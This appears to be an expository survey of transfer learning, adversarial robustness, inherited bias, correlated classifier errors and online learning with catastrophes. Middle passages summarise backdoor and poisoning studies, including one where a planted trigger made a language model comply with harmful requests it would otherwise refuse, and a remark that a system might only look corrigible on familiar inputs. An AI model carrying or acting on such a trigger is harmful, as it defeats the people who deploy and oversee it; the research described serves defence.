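- Training uses a smooth loss and finds the best possible weights. Kumano shows that a form of gradient descent gets there only in a two-layer special case.

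Adversarial pretraining has two drawbacks that more data does not remove. It can lower ordinary accuracy, as in the example above, even with unlimited data. The model also needs more examples of each new task for robust classification than for ordinary classification. To come within the same fixed distance of the best achievable error, it needs one example for ordinary classification but a number proportional to $\sqrt{d}$ for robust classification. Schmidt and colleagues found much the same gap for training from scratch. Pretraining removes the need for adversarial training on each task, but a handful of examples of a rare category may still be too few.

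Kumano also trained standard six-layer transformers to tell pairs of image classes apart, and tested them on classes they had not seen in pretraining. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8% and ordinary accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%. Guessing between two classes gives 50%, so the robust accuracies are modest. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works at the scale of today's largest models.

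Missing data is only part of why classifiers fail under attack. A developer who adds data but keeps the ordinary training objective can get a more accurate classifier that is just as easy to fool.

### Other kinds of attack

All of these experiments limit the attacker to small changes, and robustness to one kind of small change doesn't guarantee robustness to another. RobustBench tests some models with a limit on the total size of the change instead of on each number. This total is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each number scaled from 0 to 1, and the usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker who changes only one number can change it by about 128 out of 255, far more than the 8 allowed in the other test. But changing all 3,072 numbers by 8, which the other test allows, gives a total of about 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 limit.

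Real attackers have many more options. A sticker on a stop sign drastically changes a small part of the picture. Slightly turning or shifting a photograph leaves it just as clear to a person but can change many of its numbers by much more than 8. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites earlier findings that leading models are vulnerable to such shifts and rotations. The rounding trick in Schmidt and colleagues' second model has the same weakness, because it removes every change smaller than 1 but does nothing against an attacker who can flip a few numbers.

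Developers can include stickers or rotations in adversarial training, but they have to think of them first. They can also retrain on attacks that people find after deployment, but learning from data that opponents shape has its own problems. Adversarial pretraining also doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker who has tampered with the pretrained model, for instance by hiding a trigger in it. Before relying on a robust pretrained model, an engineer should list the changes an attacker could actually make, such as stickers on a road sign or reworded text for a spam filter, and measure the model's accuracy under each.

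## Flaws that a pretrained model passes on

Fine-tuning keeps much of what a model learned in pretraining, which can include flaws. A pretrained model may rely on misleading cues or respond to a trigger that someone planted in its training data. Classifiers built on the same pretrained model may also fail on the same inputs. Step 2 is based on the assumption that what pretraining supplies is useful, so it matters how often these flaws survive fine-tuning and what removes them.

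### Biases that survive fine-tuning

A bias can survive fine-tuning when no task example changes the weights behind it, which is also why the earlier logistic regression model still worked at night. Suppose a model learned in pretraining that a yellow square means "dog". If no image in the task data contains a yellow square, nothing in fine-tuning trains the model to unlearn this.

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs, pretrained a network on the result and fine-tuned it on other datasets without any squares. Adding the square to a test image turned a right answer into a wrong one more often than it did for a network pretrained on unaltered ImageNet. The effect was strong with a linear probe and weaker with full fine-tuning, especially in architectures other than the ResNet-18 they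 mainly used. The number of pretraining images with a square made no clear difference to how much of the bias transferred.

Yellow squares are artificial cues that don't get into datasets by accident, so the researchers also tested more natural ones. In one experiment, the dogs in the pretraining images always appeared with people and the cats never did. After fine-tuning on 485 cat images and 485 dog images, none of which included people, the classifier still depended heavily on whether a person was in the picture.

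Ordinary ImageNet models have such biases even when nobody plants them deliberately. They tend to predict "chain-link fence" for images that contain a chain-like pattern. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned one of these models on CIFAR-10, which has no fence class, and laid a chain pattern over the test images. The model's predictions became concentrated in particular classes. A network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 still spread its predictions almost evenly over the ten classes, so here pretraining introduced a weakness that the small dataset alone would not have caused.

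### Correcting a bias with task data

Fixing the task data can remove an inherited bias, depending on how the model is adapted. When Salman and colleagues scattered yellow squares at random across the classes of the task dataset, full fine-tuning removed the bias, but linear probing did not fully remove it. This is a drawback of linear probing, which often does well under distribution shift.

Fine-tuning on balanced data did not always work, though. They pretrained another network to tell old faces from young ones on photographs where 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young ones were women. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 photographs with equal numbers of old men, young men, old women and young women. Even after full fine-tuning, the classifier relied on gender more than a classifier pretrained on balanced data did.

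Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, got more encouraging results. They pretrained one network to tell men from women, which made its features strongly gendered, and others on less gendered tasks such as spotting hats. After full fine-tuning on 1,024 photographs from CelebA, the gendered network was more biased than the others on only 4 of 11 facial attributes, including blond hair and bags under the eyes. Inherited bias was worse when the attribute was harder to see than gender, when it was correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, and when there were few fine-tuning images. The difference disappeared with about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags.

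Wang and Russakovsky also showed how much a modest change to the task data can help. In one test, they fine-tuned MoCo, a public pretrained model, on 1,024 images and raised the share of women among the people labelled as having eye bags from only 20%. In the table, AUC measures how well the classifier ranks faces with eye bags above those without (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The last column shows how much more often it wrongly saw eye bags on men than on women.

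| Women's share of eye-bag images in fine-tuning | AUC | Gap in false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points |

Reweighting the existing images to imitate a 40% share, which needs no new data, cut the gap from 45 points to 17.

A similar change helped with household objects from poorer countries, which many image collections underrepresent. With 128 fine-tuning images, 10% of them from a geographically diverse collection, a model pretrained on ImageNet recognised 8.4% of that collection's test objects. A model with more diverse pretraining data recognised 13.1%. Doubling the diverse share of the fine-tuning images, by about 13 photographs, raised the ImageNet model's accuracy to 21.7%. All three accuracies are poor, but the extra photographs improved accuracy more than the more diverse pretraining data did.

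Balanced data failed in one study, while small changes succeeded in the other. Wang and Russakovsky point out that Salman and colleagues froze most of the network, which explains the result for the yellow squares but not for the faces, where the bias also survived full fine-tuning. Perhaps fine-tuning had little left to correct in the face model because it had already learned the same task, telling old from young, with the bias built in. Wang and Russakovsky say that engineers may need to over-correct, going beyond the proportions expected in use. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also went well beyond ordinary balancing with the 64 images that reduced a CLIP model's reliance on gender.

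Auditing the finished classifier for bias seems safer than auditing the pretrained model and rejecting it if it is biased. An engineer could, for instance, add a suspect cue to test images and see whether the classifier's answers change. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared many CLIP models and found that bias before adaptation poorly predicted bias afterwards. It attributes this to different models converging on the same representation when developers adapt them to the same language model. That explanation may not apply to a linear probe. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), however, cites evidence that reducing bias before fine-tuning does reduce the bias passed on, though it notes that most research on the subject concerns language.

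Avoiding pretraining is rarely attractive. In Wang and Russakovsky's comparison, networks trained from scratch were fairer but much less accurate until they had close to the full 130,000 images. Training from scratch also doesn't always reduce bias. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) reports that ImageNet pretraining passes on some reliance on where an object appears in the picture, but fine-tuned models seemed to rely on position slightly less than models trained from scratch.

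### Hidden triggers in a downloaded model

An attacker can also plant a flaw on purpose. A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg tested whether a backdoor would survive transfer learning. They trained a classifier of US traffic signs to misclassify any sign with a certain sticker on it. Then, like an unsuspecting user who had downloaded the network, they kept its early layers and retrained the last three on clean images of Swedish signs.

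| Downloaded network | Accuracy on ordinary Swedish signs | Accuracy on signs with the sticker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Tampered | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The tampered network did slightly better on ordinary signs, so a standard test would not have revealed the tampering. A stronger version of the attack lowered accuracy on stickered signs to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs to 68.3%, which made the attack easier to detect.

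These were small networks, and the user froze most of the layers. Salman and colleagues' results suggest that full fine-tuning would have weakened the backdoor. Their more reliable fix, adding the trigger to the task data at random, requires knowing the trigger.

### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

An attacker who can't tamper with a model directly may still be able to publish web text that ends up in its pretraining data. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed share of that data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

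In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that planting a behaviour in a language model takes about the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more clean text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

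Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they planted a trigger that made an 8-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Developers therefore can't count on clean data to dilute the poison. Large pretrained models are attractive for rare categories because they can learn from few examples, but this ability also lets them learn from a few poisoned ones.

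A spam filter built on a poisoned language model might misjudge any message that contains the trigger, but the study did not test classifiers. Anthropic stresses in its summary that producing gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour, and that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

It is also unclear whether such triggers survive the further training that developers give a model before release. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites Souly and colleagues as showing that the triggers survive, but Souly and colleagues say they did not assess this and that earlier findings are inconclusive. They found that continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a different trigger, which switched the model's output from English to German. How quickly it weakened varied with how they had mixed in the poison, but with only three cases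 they drew no conclusion about why.

Developers can filter the data before training or search the trained model for triggers, though Souly and colleagues named these defences without testing them. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the model. But *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), which proposes a defence based on rewriting text, says that there is currently no known way to effectively remove a backdoor introduced by fine-tuning from a deployed model. It is therefore better to inspect the data before training, but someone who downloads a finished model usually can't do that. They have to rely on the provider, as Gu and colleagues stressed in 2017.

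A classifier trained from scratch inherits no triggers, but its own training data can still contain some. Attackers can also insert them into data collected after deployment.

### Classifiers that fail on the same inputs

If a hundred companies build on one public model, they may all get the same inputs wrong. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this by comparing how often all the classifiers fail a person with how often they would if their errors were independent:

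$$H = \frac{P(\text{all } k \text{ classifiers fail})}{P(\text{classifier 1 fails}) \times \cdots \times P(\text{classifier } k \text{ fails})}$$

Suppose two classifiers each misclassify 10% of people. If their errors were independent, they would overlap for 1% of people. If they actually overlap for 5%, then $H$ is 5.

Bommasani and colleagues expected sharing to raise $H$. On loan and census data, classifiers trained on the same examples generally failed together more than classifiers trained on separate samples from the same source, although their accuracies were nearly identical. But on CelebA, pairs of classifiers, one for earrings and one for necklaces, failed together less when both were built on the pretrained model CLIP than when they were trained from scratch. The researchers conjecture that networks trained only on CelebA pick up its quirks, while CLIP's much broader pretraining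 discourages this. Linear probes failed together more than fully fine-tuned models, both among the classifiers built on CLIP and among text classifiers built on a shared language model.

So sharing a base model does not always make joint failures worse, and training from scratch on one small public dataset may be worse than sharing one. However, the experiment did not compare classifiers built on one base model with classifiers built on several, which are the options many engineers choose between.

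Commercial systems from different companies also often fail on the same inputs. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined three commercial systems for each of three tasks, on eleven datasets in all. On one set of spoken digits, the systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on about 2.7% of recordings, but they failed on 12.9%. On every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than independent errors would predict. This may be because some inputs are harder, although the researchers had no trouble labelling the examples they looked at.

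Upgrades did little to fix these failures. When one system improved, inputs that both of the others got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed, but only about 10% of the errors it did fix.

Shared mistakes can do harm even when the shared system is the best one available. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that decision-makers, such as employers screening applicants, can make worse decisions overall after they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each used before.

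If a classifier is a linear probe on a public network, attackers can also prepare in advance. They can download the network and study which small changes to an input move its features furthest, without access to the classifier itself. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which one small change fooled models of different architectures, so keeping the choice of network secret may not help much.

### Using several base models

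A natural response is to build on two or three different pretrained models and compare their answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 language models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random errors. A system that sends disagreements to a person would catch the other 40% of joint errors, as well as every case in which only one model was wrong.

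Choosing models from different developers helps somewhat to reduce shared errors. Among 349 openly available models, agreement on errors averaged 42%. It was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. But more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even across different developers and architectures. The second model whose errors overlap least with the first model's may therefore be a less accurate one, which would raise more false alarms for people to check.

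## What online learning guarantees, and what it leaves open

Where pretraining falls short, the argument depends on step 3, that deployment supplies the missing examples in time. Online learning theory has exact results about how many mistakes a classifier makes while learning this way, and they assume very little about the data. But they limit only the total number of mistakes, and a classifier with a low total, like one with a low average error, can still fail on rare categories.

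### Learning in rounds

Shalev-Shwartz (2011), in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, describes online learning as a series of rounds. In round $t$, the learner receives an input $x_t$, predicts its label, sees the true label $y_t$ and updates its prediction rule. For example, a program could predict each evening whether it will rain the next day, then update its rule once that day has passed. Every prediction counts toward the learner's measured performance, so there is no separate test set.

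Most learning theory assumes that examples come at random from a fixed distribution. Online learning theory drops this assumption and allows inputs in any order. An opponent may even choose them after watching the learner's earlier predictions. The theory then needs another assumption, because an unrestricted opponent could wait for each prediction and declare it wrong. The simplest is that one rule in a known set labels every input correctly.

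### The halving algorithm

Suppose we have 1,000,000 candidate rules for recognising spam, and one of them is always right, but we don't know which. The halving algorithm keeps every rule that has been right so far and predicts whatever the majority of them predict. When the prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong too, and the algorithm discards them. After $M$ mistakes, at most $1{,}000{,}000 / 2^M$ rules remain. The perfect rule always survives, so this number can't fall below 1, and

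$$M \le \log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$$

The algorithm therefore makes at most 19 mistakes, even if it classifies a billion emails. A learner that followed any one surviving rule might discard only one rule per mistake, so it could make 999,999 mistakes.

In his lecture slides, *IML Lecture 1 Online Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz notes that the halving algorithm can learn any Python program shorter than $b$ bits with at most $b$ mistakes. But its running time grows with the number of candidate programs, and there are about $2^{1000}$ programs shorter than 1,000 bits. The bound covers how much feedback a learner needs, but not whether any computer could run the algorithm.

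Some simple sets of rules have no mistake bound. Suppose each rule flags an email as spam if its score, between 0 and 1, exceeds the rule's threshold. An opponent can send an email with a score of 0.5, declare the prediction wrong, and repeat this at the midpoint of whatever range of thresholds is still possible. The opponent can force only 19 mistakes this way if there are a million evenly spaced thresholds, but can force mistakes indefinitely if the threshold can be any number between 0 and 1. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) recounts Littlestone's theorem that the best achievable mistake bound equals the number of mistakes an opponent can force, which is called the Littlestone dimension.

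### Regret when no rule is perfect

In practice, every candidate makes some mistakes, and halving would discard the best one after its first. The usual response is to measure the learner by its regret, which compares it with the best fixed predictor in a set $H$:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}[p_t \ne y_t] - \min_{h \in H} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}[h(x_t) \ne y_t]$$

Here $p_t$ is the learner's prediction, and each term counts 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.

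Even low regret is impossible if the opponent sees each prediction before choosing the label, by an argument Shalev-Shwartz credits to Cover. Suppose there are two predictors, one that always answers "spam" and one that never does. The opponent can make the learner wrong in all $T$ rounds, but one of the two predictors will have been right in at least half of them, so the regret is at least $T/2$. The learner can avoid this by randomising its predictions. The opponent may still know the learner's method and all its past choices, but must fix each label before the learner's next coin toss.

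The weighted-experts algorithm, also known as Hedge, gives each of $N$ predictors a starting weight of 1 and multiplies a predictor's weight by $e^{-\eta}$ each time that predictor errs. In each round, the algorithm picks a predictor at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows its prediction.

To see why this works, compare two facts about the total weight. It can't fall below the best predictor's weight, which is $e^{-\eta L^*}$ if that predictor makes $L^*$ mistakes. But whenever the learner has a high chance of erring, much of the weight lies on predictors that err, so the total falls sharply. The learner therefore can't have many such rounds. Working this through gives

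$$\text{expected mistakes} \le L^* + \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

and the best choice of $\eta$, which is $\sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, makes the expected regret at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

With 1,000,000 inputs and 1,000 predictors, this comes to about 1,858 extra mistakes, or 0.19% of inputs. If the best predictor gets 2% of inputs wrong, the learner gets at most about 2.19% wrong on average. With 1,000,000 predictors, the bound rises only to about 2,628 extra mistakes.

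No other algorithm could do much better. *Model Theory and Machine Learning* (2018) cites a proof that an opponent can force a regret of $\sqrt{dT/8}$, where $d$ is the Littlestone dimension and $T$ is the number of rounds. For 1,000 predictors, $d$ can be as high as 9, which gives about 1,061 extra mistakes over a million rounds.

### How a rare category disappears in the total

If a rare category appears 100 times among the million inputs, a learner that misclassifies all 100 has used only about 5% of the 1,858 extra mistakes the bound allows.

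For example, suppose one predictor is always right and the other 999 are wrong only on the rare category. With the best $\eta$ for a million inputs, about 0.0074, each mistake lowers a predictor's weight by less than 1%. Even after all 100 rare examples, the perfect predictor has only about 2.1 times the weight of each of the others, so the learner follows it about 0.2% of the time. On average, the learner misses more than 99 of the 100 rare examples.

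Halving would have needed only one mistake here, because the first rare example would have eliminated the other 999 predictors. But it would have discarded the good predictor after a single wrong label. A larger $\eta$ is a compromise, since it makes the learner respond faster to each mistake but also to wrong labels.

If engineers can recognise a group of inputs in advance, they can run a separate copy of the algorithm for it. For 100 images taken at night, the bound is then about 19 extra mistakes. This doesn't work for horse-drawn carts, because a system that could pick them out in advance would already have solved the problem.

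Online learning also can't make rare examples arrive sooner, though it can make better use of them once they do. If a category appears once in 100,000 inputs, collecting ten examples takes about a million inputs. A clinic that reads a hundred scans a day would need about 27 years to read that many.

### Labels and the comparison predictor

University of Washington lecture notes list immediate feedback after each prediction as a basic feature of online learning. But fewer labels can be enough if the learner gets them before it acts. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use a result by Russo and colleagues for a learner that asks for the right answer on a random share $p$ of inputs before acting on them. With $N$ predictors, its expected regret is at most $2 \ln N / p^2$. For 1,000 predictors and a 10% share, the bound is about 1,382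 mistakes, slightly lower than with a label after every prediction. With a 1% share, it rises to about 138,000, or 14% of a million inputs. A random 1% would also include, on average, only one of the 100 rare examples.

Low regret is useful only if the comparison predictor is good. If every candidate misses horse-drawn carts, a learner with zero regret may miss them all too. Adding candidates barely raises the regret bound, but it helps only if at least one of them recognizes the carts. A thousand fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model may not include such a predictor, since classifiers with a common base often fail on the same inputs.

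The comparison is also with a fixed predictor, which is a low standard when conditions change. If one predictor is always right in summer but wrong half the time in winter, and another is the reverse, each is wrong on 25% of inputs over a year. The bound then allows the learner an error rate of about 25.2%, although switching predictors twice a year would have avoided every mistake.

### Opponents who choose the inputs

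The bounds hold for every possible sequence of inputs, including one that an opponent has chosen, because the proofs assume nothing about where the inputs came from. As a defence against adversarial inputs, this guarantee is much weaker than robust accuracy, which requires a classifier to be right on every permitted version of an input.

Regret compares the learner's mistakes with those of the other predictors, and only on the inputs that arrive. If a spammer sends 1,000 disguised messages that fool all the candidates, every message may get through and the regret is still zero. If the best candidate would have caught them all, missing all 1,000 would still be within the bound of 1,858 for a million emails. Halving would let at most 19 messages through, but only if one of the candidate rules withstands every disguise the spammer tries.

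The regret bound for randomised predictions doesn't cover most deployed classifiers, because they use no randomness. A spammer can send variations of a message to their own account until one gets through, then send that one to everyone else. The bound also counts mistakes against the labels the learner receives, so it guarantees little about true accuracy if the opponent supplies some of those labels.

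### Cheap mistakes and costly ones

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Low-Stakes Alignment* that a guarantee of this kind is enough when no single decision matters much. If the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but with continued retraining it eventually adapts, and its mistakes do little harm in total. He adds that the standard training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, satisfies a regret bound for convex losses, whose graphs are bowl-shaped. Researchers usually can't prove much of interest about neural networks, so even for a spam filter, the theorems support continued retraining only by analogy.

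The argument's first premise fails for a self-driving car, which can't make up for hitting a pedestrian by driving well for the next million miles. Making the loss for such errors much larger doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Relaxed Adversarial Training for Inner Alignment* points out that a penalty for unacceptable behaviour in the training objective gives a guarantee only on average, and only while the inputs resemble those seen in training.

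### Searching for catastrophes before deployment

In his essay *Learning with Catastrophes* (2019, first posted in 2016), Christiano proposes a way for a system to learn to avoid catastrophes without experiencing any. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. The learner interacts with the world in episodes, and each episode produces a transcript of what the learner observed and did. For a classifier, a transcript is one input and the label it assigned.

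Christiano's main addition to online learning is an oracle, such as a human reviewer, that can judge whether a transcript is catastrophic. The oracle can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can begin before the system is used, but there is no time to consult it during real use. Christiano also assumes that some policy never causes a catastrophe, whatever the world does, and requires the learner to do as well as the best such policy.

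Before each real episode, the developer searches through every possible environment for one in which the learner would cause a catastrophe. If there is one, the developer adds the transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and searches again. Christiano argues that this must end because a competent learner needs at most about as many corrections as the rounds it takes to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus one for each episode.

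Suppose the halving algorithm starts with a million rules, one of which is perfect, and the oracle can identify every wrong answer. Each failure that the search finds removes at least half of the remaining rules, so after at most 19 corrections there are no failures left to find. The mistakes that would otherwise happen in use happen during the search instead, and the classifier is right on every input when it is deployed.

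An exhaustive search for inputs that cause catastrophes is impractical, because even a 28-by-28-pixel image with only black and white pixels has $2^{784}$ possible versions, or about $10^{236}$. Christiano therefore suggests training a second model to find such inputs instead. If it finds none in a set number of attempts, the developer hopes that none will occur in the real world either. Christiano thinks this form of adversarial training has serious problems and can't work alone, but that other techniques could complement it.

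Daniel Ziegler and colleagues tried the approach on a real classifier in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. The classifier had to reject text completions that described injuries, and people used a software tool to help them look for failures. Human searchers can make failures harder to find, but unlike an exhaustive search, they can't show that none remain.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Christiano's essay that it makes a strong assumption by supposing an always-safe policy exists. If the world can do anything and the oracle judges only outcomes, some disasters will happen whatever the learner does. Another commenter, rmoehn, replied that the oracle also sees the learner's actions, and that Christiano counts a transcript as catastrophic only if the decision was terrible and the observations were ones the learner should be able to handle.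 Under this definition, a car that misses a stop sign buried in snow might not count. Shah answered that the method then prevents only foreseeable catastrophes, and that the essay should have said the oracle must be able to tell which catastrophes are foreseeable, and rmoehn agreed.

Shah also doubted the method was necessary. He thought even a fairly weak system might know enough to avoid catastrophes if it was corrigible, meaning that it helps people correct it. Wei Dai, a fellow commenter, replied that without such training a system might only look corrigible on familiar inputs, and Shah accepted this.

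### A separate exploration phase

*Online Learning 2*, a post that describes an idea of the researcher Jessica Taylor, is about how many trials it takes to find a safe option when catastrophes are rare. It treats this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among $K$ options, called arms, and sees only the result of the one it chose. An arm could be a candidate classifier. During an exploration phase, the learner is allowed to choose catastrophic arms, because the consequences are simulated or people merely review them. It must then settle on one arm to deploy.

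Each arm's payoff is its reward, at most $b$, minus its catastrophic risk divided by a tiny risk tolerance $\tau$. To find an arm within $\epsilon$ of the best with probability $1 - \delta$, a standard algorithm that samples ordinary inputs needs a number of trials proportional to

$$\frac{K\left(b + 1/\tau\right)^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

This is enormous when $\tau$ is tiny, since the learner has to wait for rare dangerous inputs to turn up by chance.

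Taylor's idea is to sample from a guess about which inputs are dangerous. The learner corrects for the fact that the guess produces these inputs more often than real use would, and it caps the penalty for any one failure. The guess must contain a "grain of truth", which means that it gives each input at least $1/a$ of the probability it has in the true distribution of dangerous inputs. The required number of trials is then proportional to

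$$\frac{K\left(b + a(\epsilon + b)\right)^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

With $b = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\tau = 10^{-6}$ and $a = 100$, this is about 80 million times fewer trials, ignoring constants.

One commenter thought this was no better than repeatedly testing an arm to check its safety, and wondered why the resources needed grew with the square of $a$. The reply was that the square was almost certainly unnecessary, but that repeated testing on ordinary inputs would still bring back the dependence on $1/\tau$ that the method was meant to avoid. The commenter explained that they had meant testing on inputs from the guess. The remaining difference is that Taylor's version can trade a small risk against reward, rather than ruling out all risk.

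The post calls the requirements "very tricky to meet". The learner must know the distribution of inputs in deployment, at least one arm must carry no risk, and the guess must contain a grain of truth for every arm. The guess may well assign zero probability to a category of failure that nobody has imagined, and then the theorem does not apply.

*Online Learning 3*, a follow-up, drops the separate phases and lets an opponent choose the stream. The learner decides at each step whether to explore safely or act for real. Both its regret and its number of exploration steps grow like $T^{5/6}$, which is 100,000 for a million inputs, again ignoring constants. For this guarantee, the learner needs estimates of how often to check each arm, and these must never be too low, nor much too high in total. It also still needs an arm that never carries risk. The post notes that many systems can stay safe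 by doing nothing, but that a self-driving car can't.

### Asking for help

Plaut and colleagues replace the oracle with a mentor who is available during use, such as a doctor who supervises a diagnostic system or a driver who can take over. The learner can ask the mentor what to do before it acts. If action $y_t$ on input $x_t$ avoids catastrophe with probability $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$, the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of these probabilities. Regret is the gap between the mentor's chance and the learner's:

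$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

where $\pi^m(x_t)$ is what the mentor would do.

Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe on each input makes this objective much stricter than ordinary regret. A classifier with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe on each input looks almost perfect on average, but it has only about a 37% chance of getting through a million inputs without a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of inputs on which the learner asks for help to approach zero as $T$ grows.

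They first prove that, in the worst case, any learner that asks about a vanishing share of inputs is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that asking about one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million inputs, and the learner asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. In their construction, each wrong action carries, on average, at least a 1-in-40,000 chance of catastrophe (taking the constant $L$ below to be 1). The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about $e^{-11}$, or less than 1 in 50,000.

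The positive theorem needs two further conditions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough, for example. The other is "local generalization", which means that what the mentor does for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one:

$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

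The algorithm runs a version of Hedge that queries the mentor on a random sample of inputs. It also queries the mentor whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has not chosen on any similar earlier input. Hedge keeps the number of mistakes small, and the extra queries limit how bad each mistake can be, because the learner acts alone only when it has a similar case to rely on.

For inputs described by $n$ numbers, the regret after $T$ inputs shrinks roughly like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the number of questions grows roughly like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Unless $n$ is small, the regret shrinks very slowly and the number of questions grows almost as fast as $T$. With $n = 10$, $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ reaches 0.01 only after $10^{42}$ inputs, and $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ is about 720,000 for a million inputs. Image classifiers typically use hundreds or thousands of features. The theorem shows that safe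 learning with a mentor is possible in principle, but its bounds are too weak to be useful for a real vision system.

Local generalization is the condition most open to doubt. Plaut and colleagues say that it has to hold only for some numerical representation of the inputs, and that in practice a detector of unfamiliar inputs could replace the distance measure. But an adversarial input can have features close to those of the wrong class. A stop sign with stickers might then look like a familiar speed limit sign, and the classifier would not request help. Plaut and colleagues defend the condition more generally by arguing that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Without one, a single mistake could be fatal however familiar the input, and they prove that no learner can avoid all mistakes, even in fairly favourable settings.

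The guarantee also depends on the quality of the mentor. Plaut and colleagues think it may be better to avoid an application if no nearly always safe mentor exists for it. The post *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* discusses an earlier theorem that required an adviser who never takes an action that loses long-term value, and describes this requirement as unsatisfactory. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), by contrast, the mentor guides a learner's exploration and need not be close to optimal.

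A learner that only avoids catastrophe might still be useless. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to learners that must also earn rewards in a world their actions can permanently change. They give the example of two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner can't rely on trial and error because a wrong first choice is final, but a mentor can point to the right action. Plaut and colleagues prove that the learner can approach the mentor's average reward while asking for help less and less often, under conditions much like those of the earlier theorem.

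### Declining to answer

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study the case where no mentor can answer in time. The learner can only act or abstain, and a single bad action can do unlimited harm. They prove that in some settings no learner can do well, and they give a cautious algorithm for others. Its regret grows as the number of inputs raised to the power $(n+1)/(n+2)$, where $n$ is again the number of features. For ten features and a million inputs, that is about 316,000 before constants. They call this the price of caution, since a learner that avoids disaster on unfamiliar inputs must give up whatever it could have gained on them.

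A learner that abstains may also lose information, because it may see the true label only when it makes a prediction. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) finds that this does little harm when an opponent plans in advance the inputs it mixes into an ordinary stream. The extra abstentions are at most of the order of $d \log^3(2T)$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the set of rules and $T$ is the number of inputs. With $d = 10$ and a million inputs, this expression is about 30,000.

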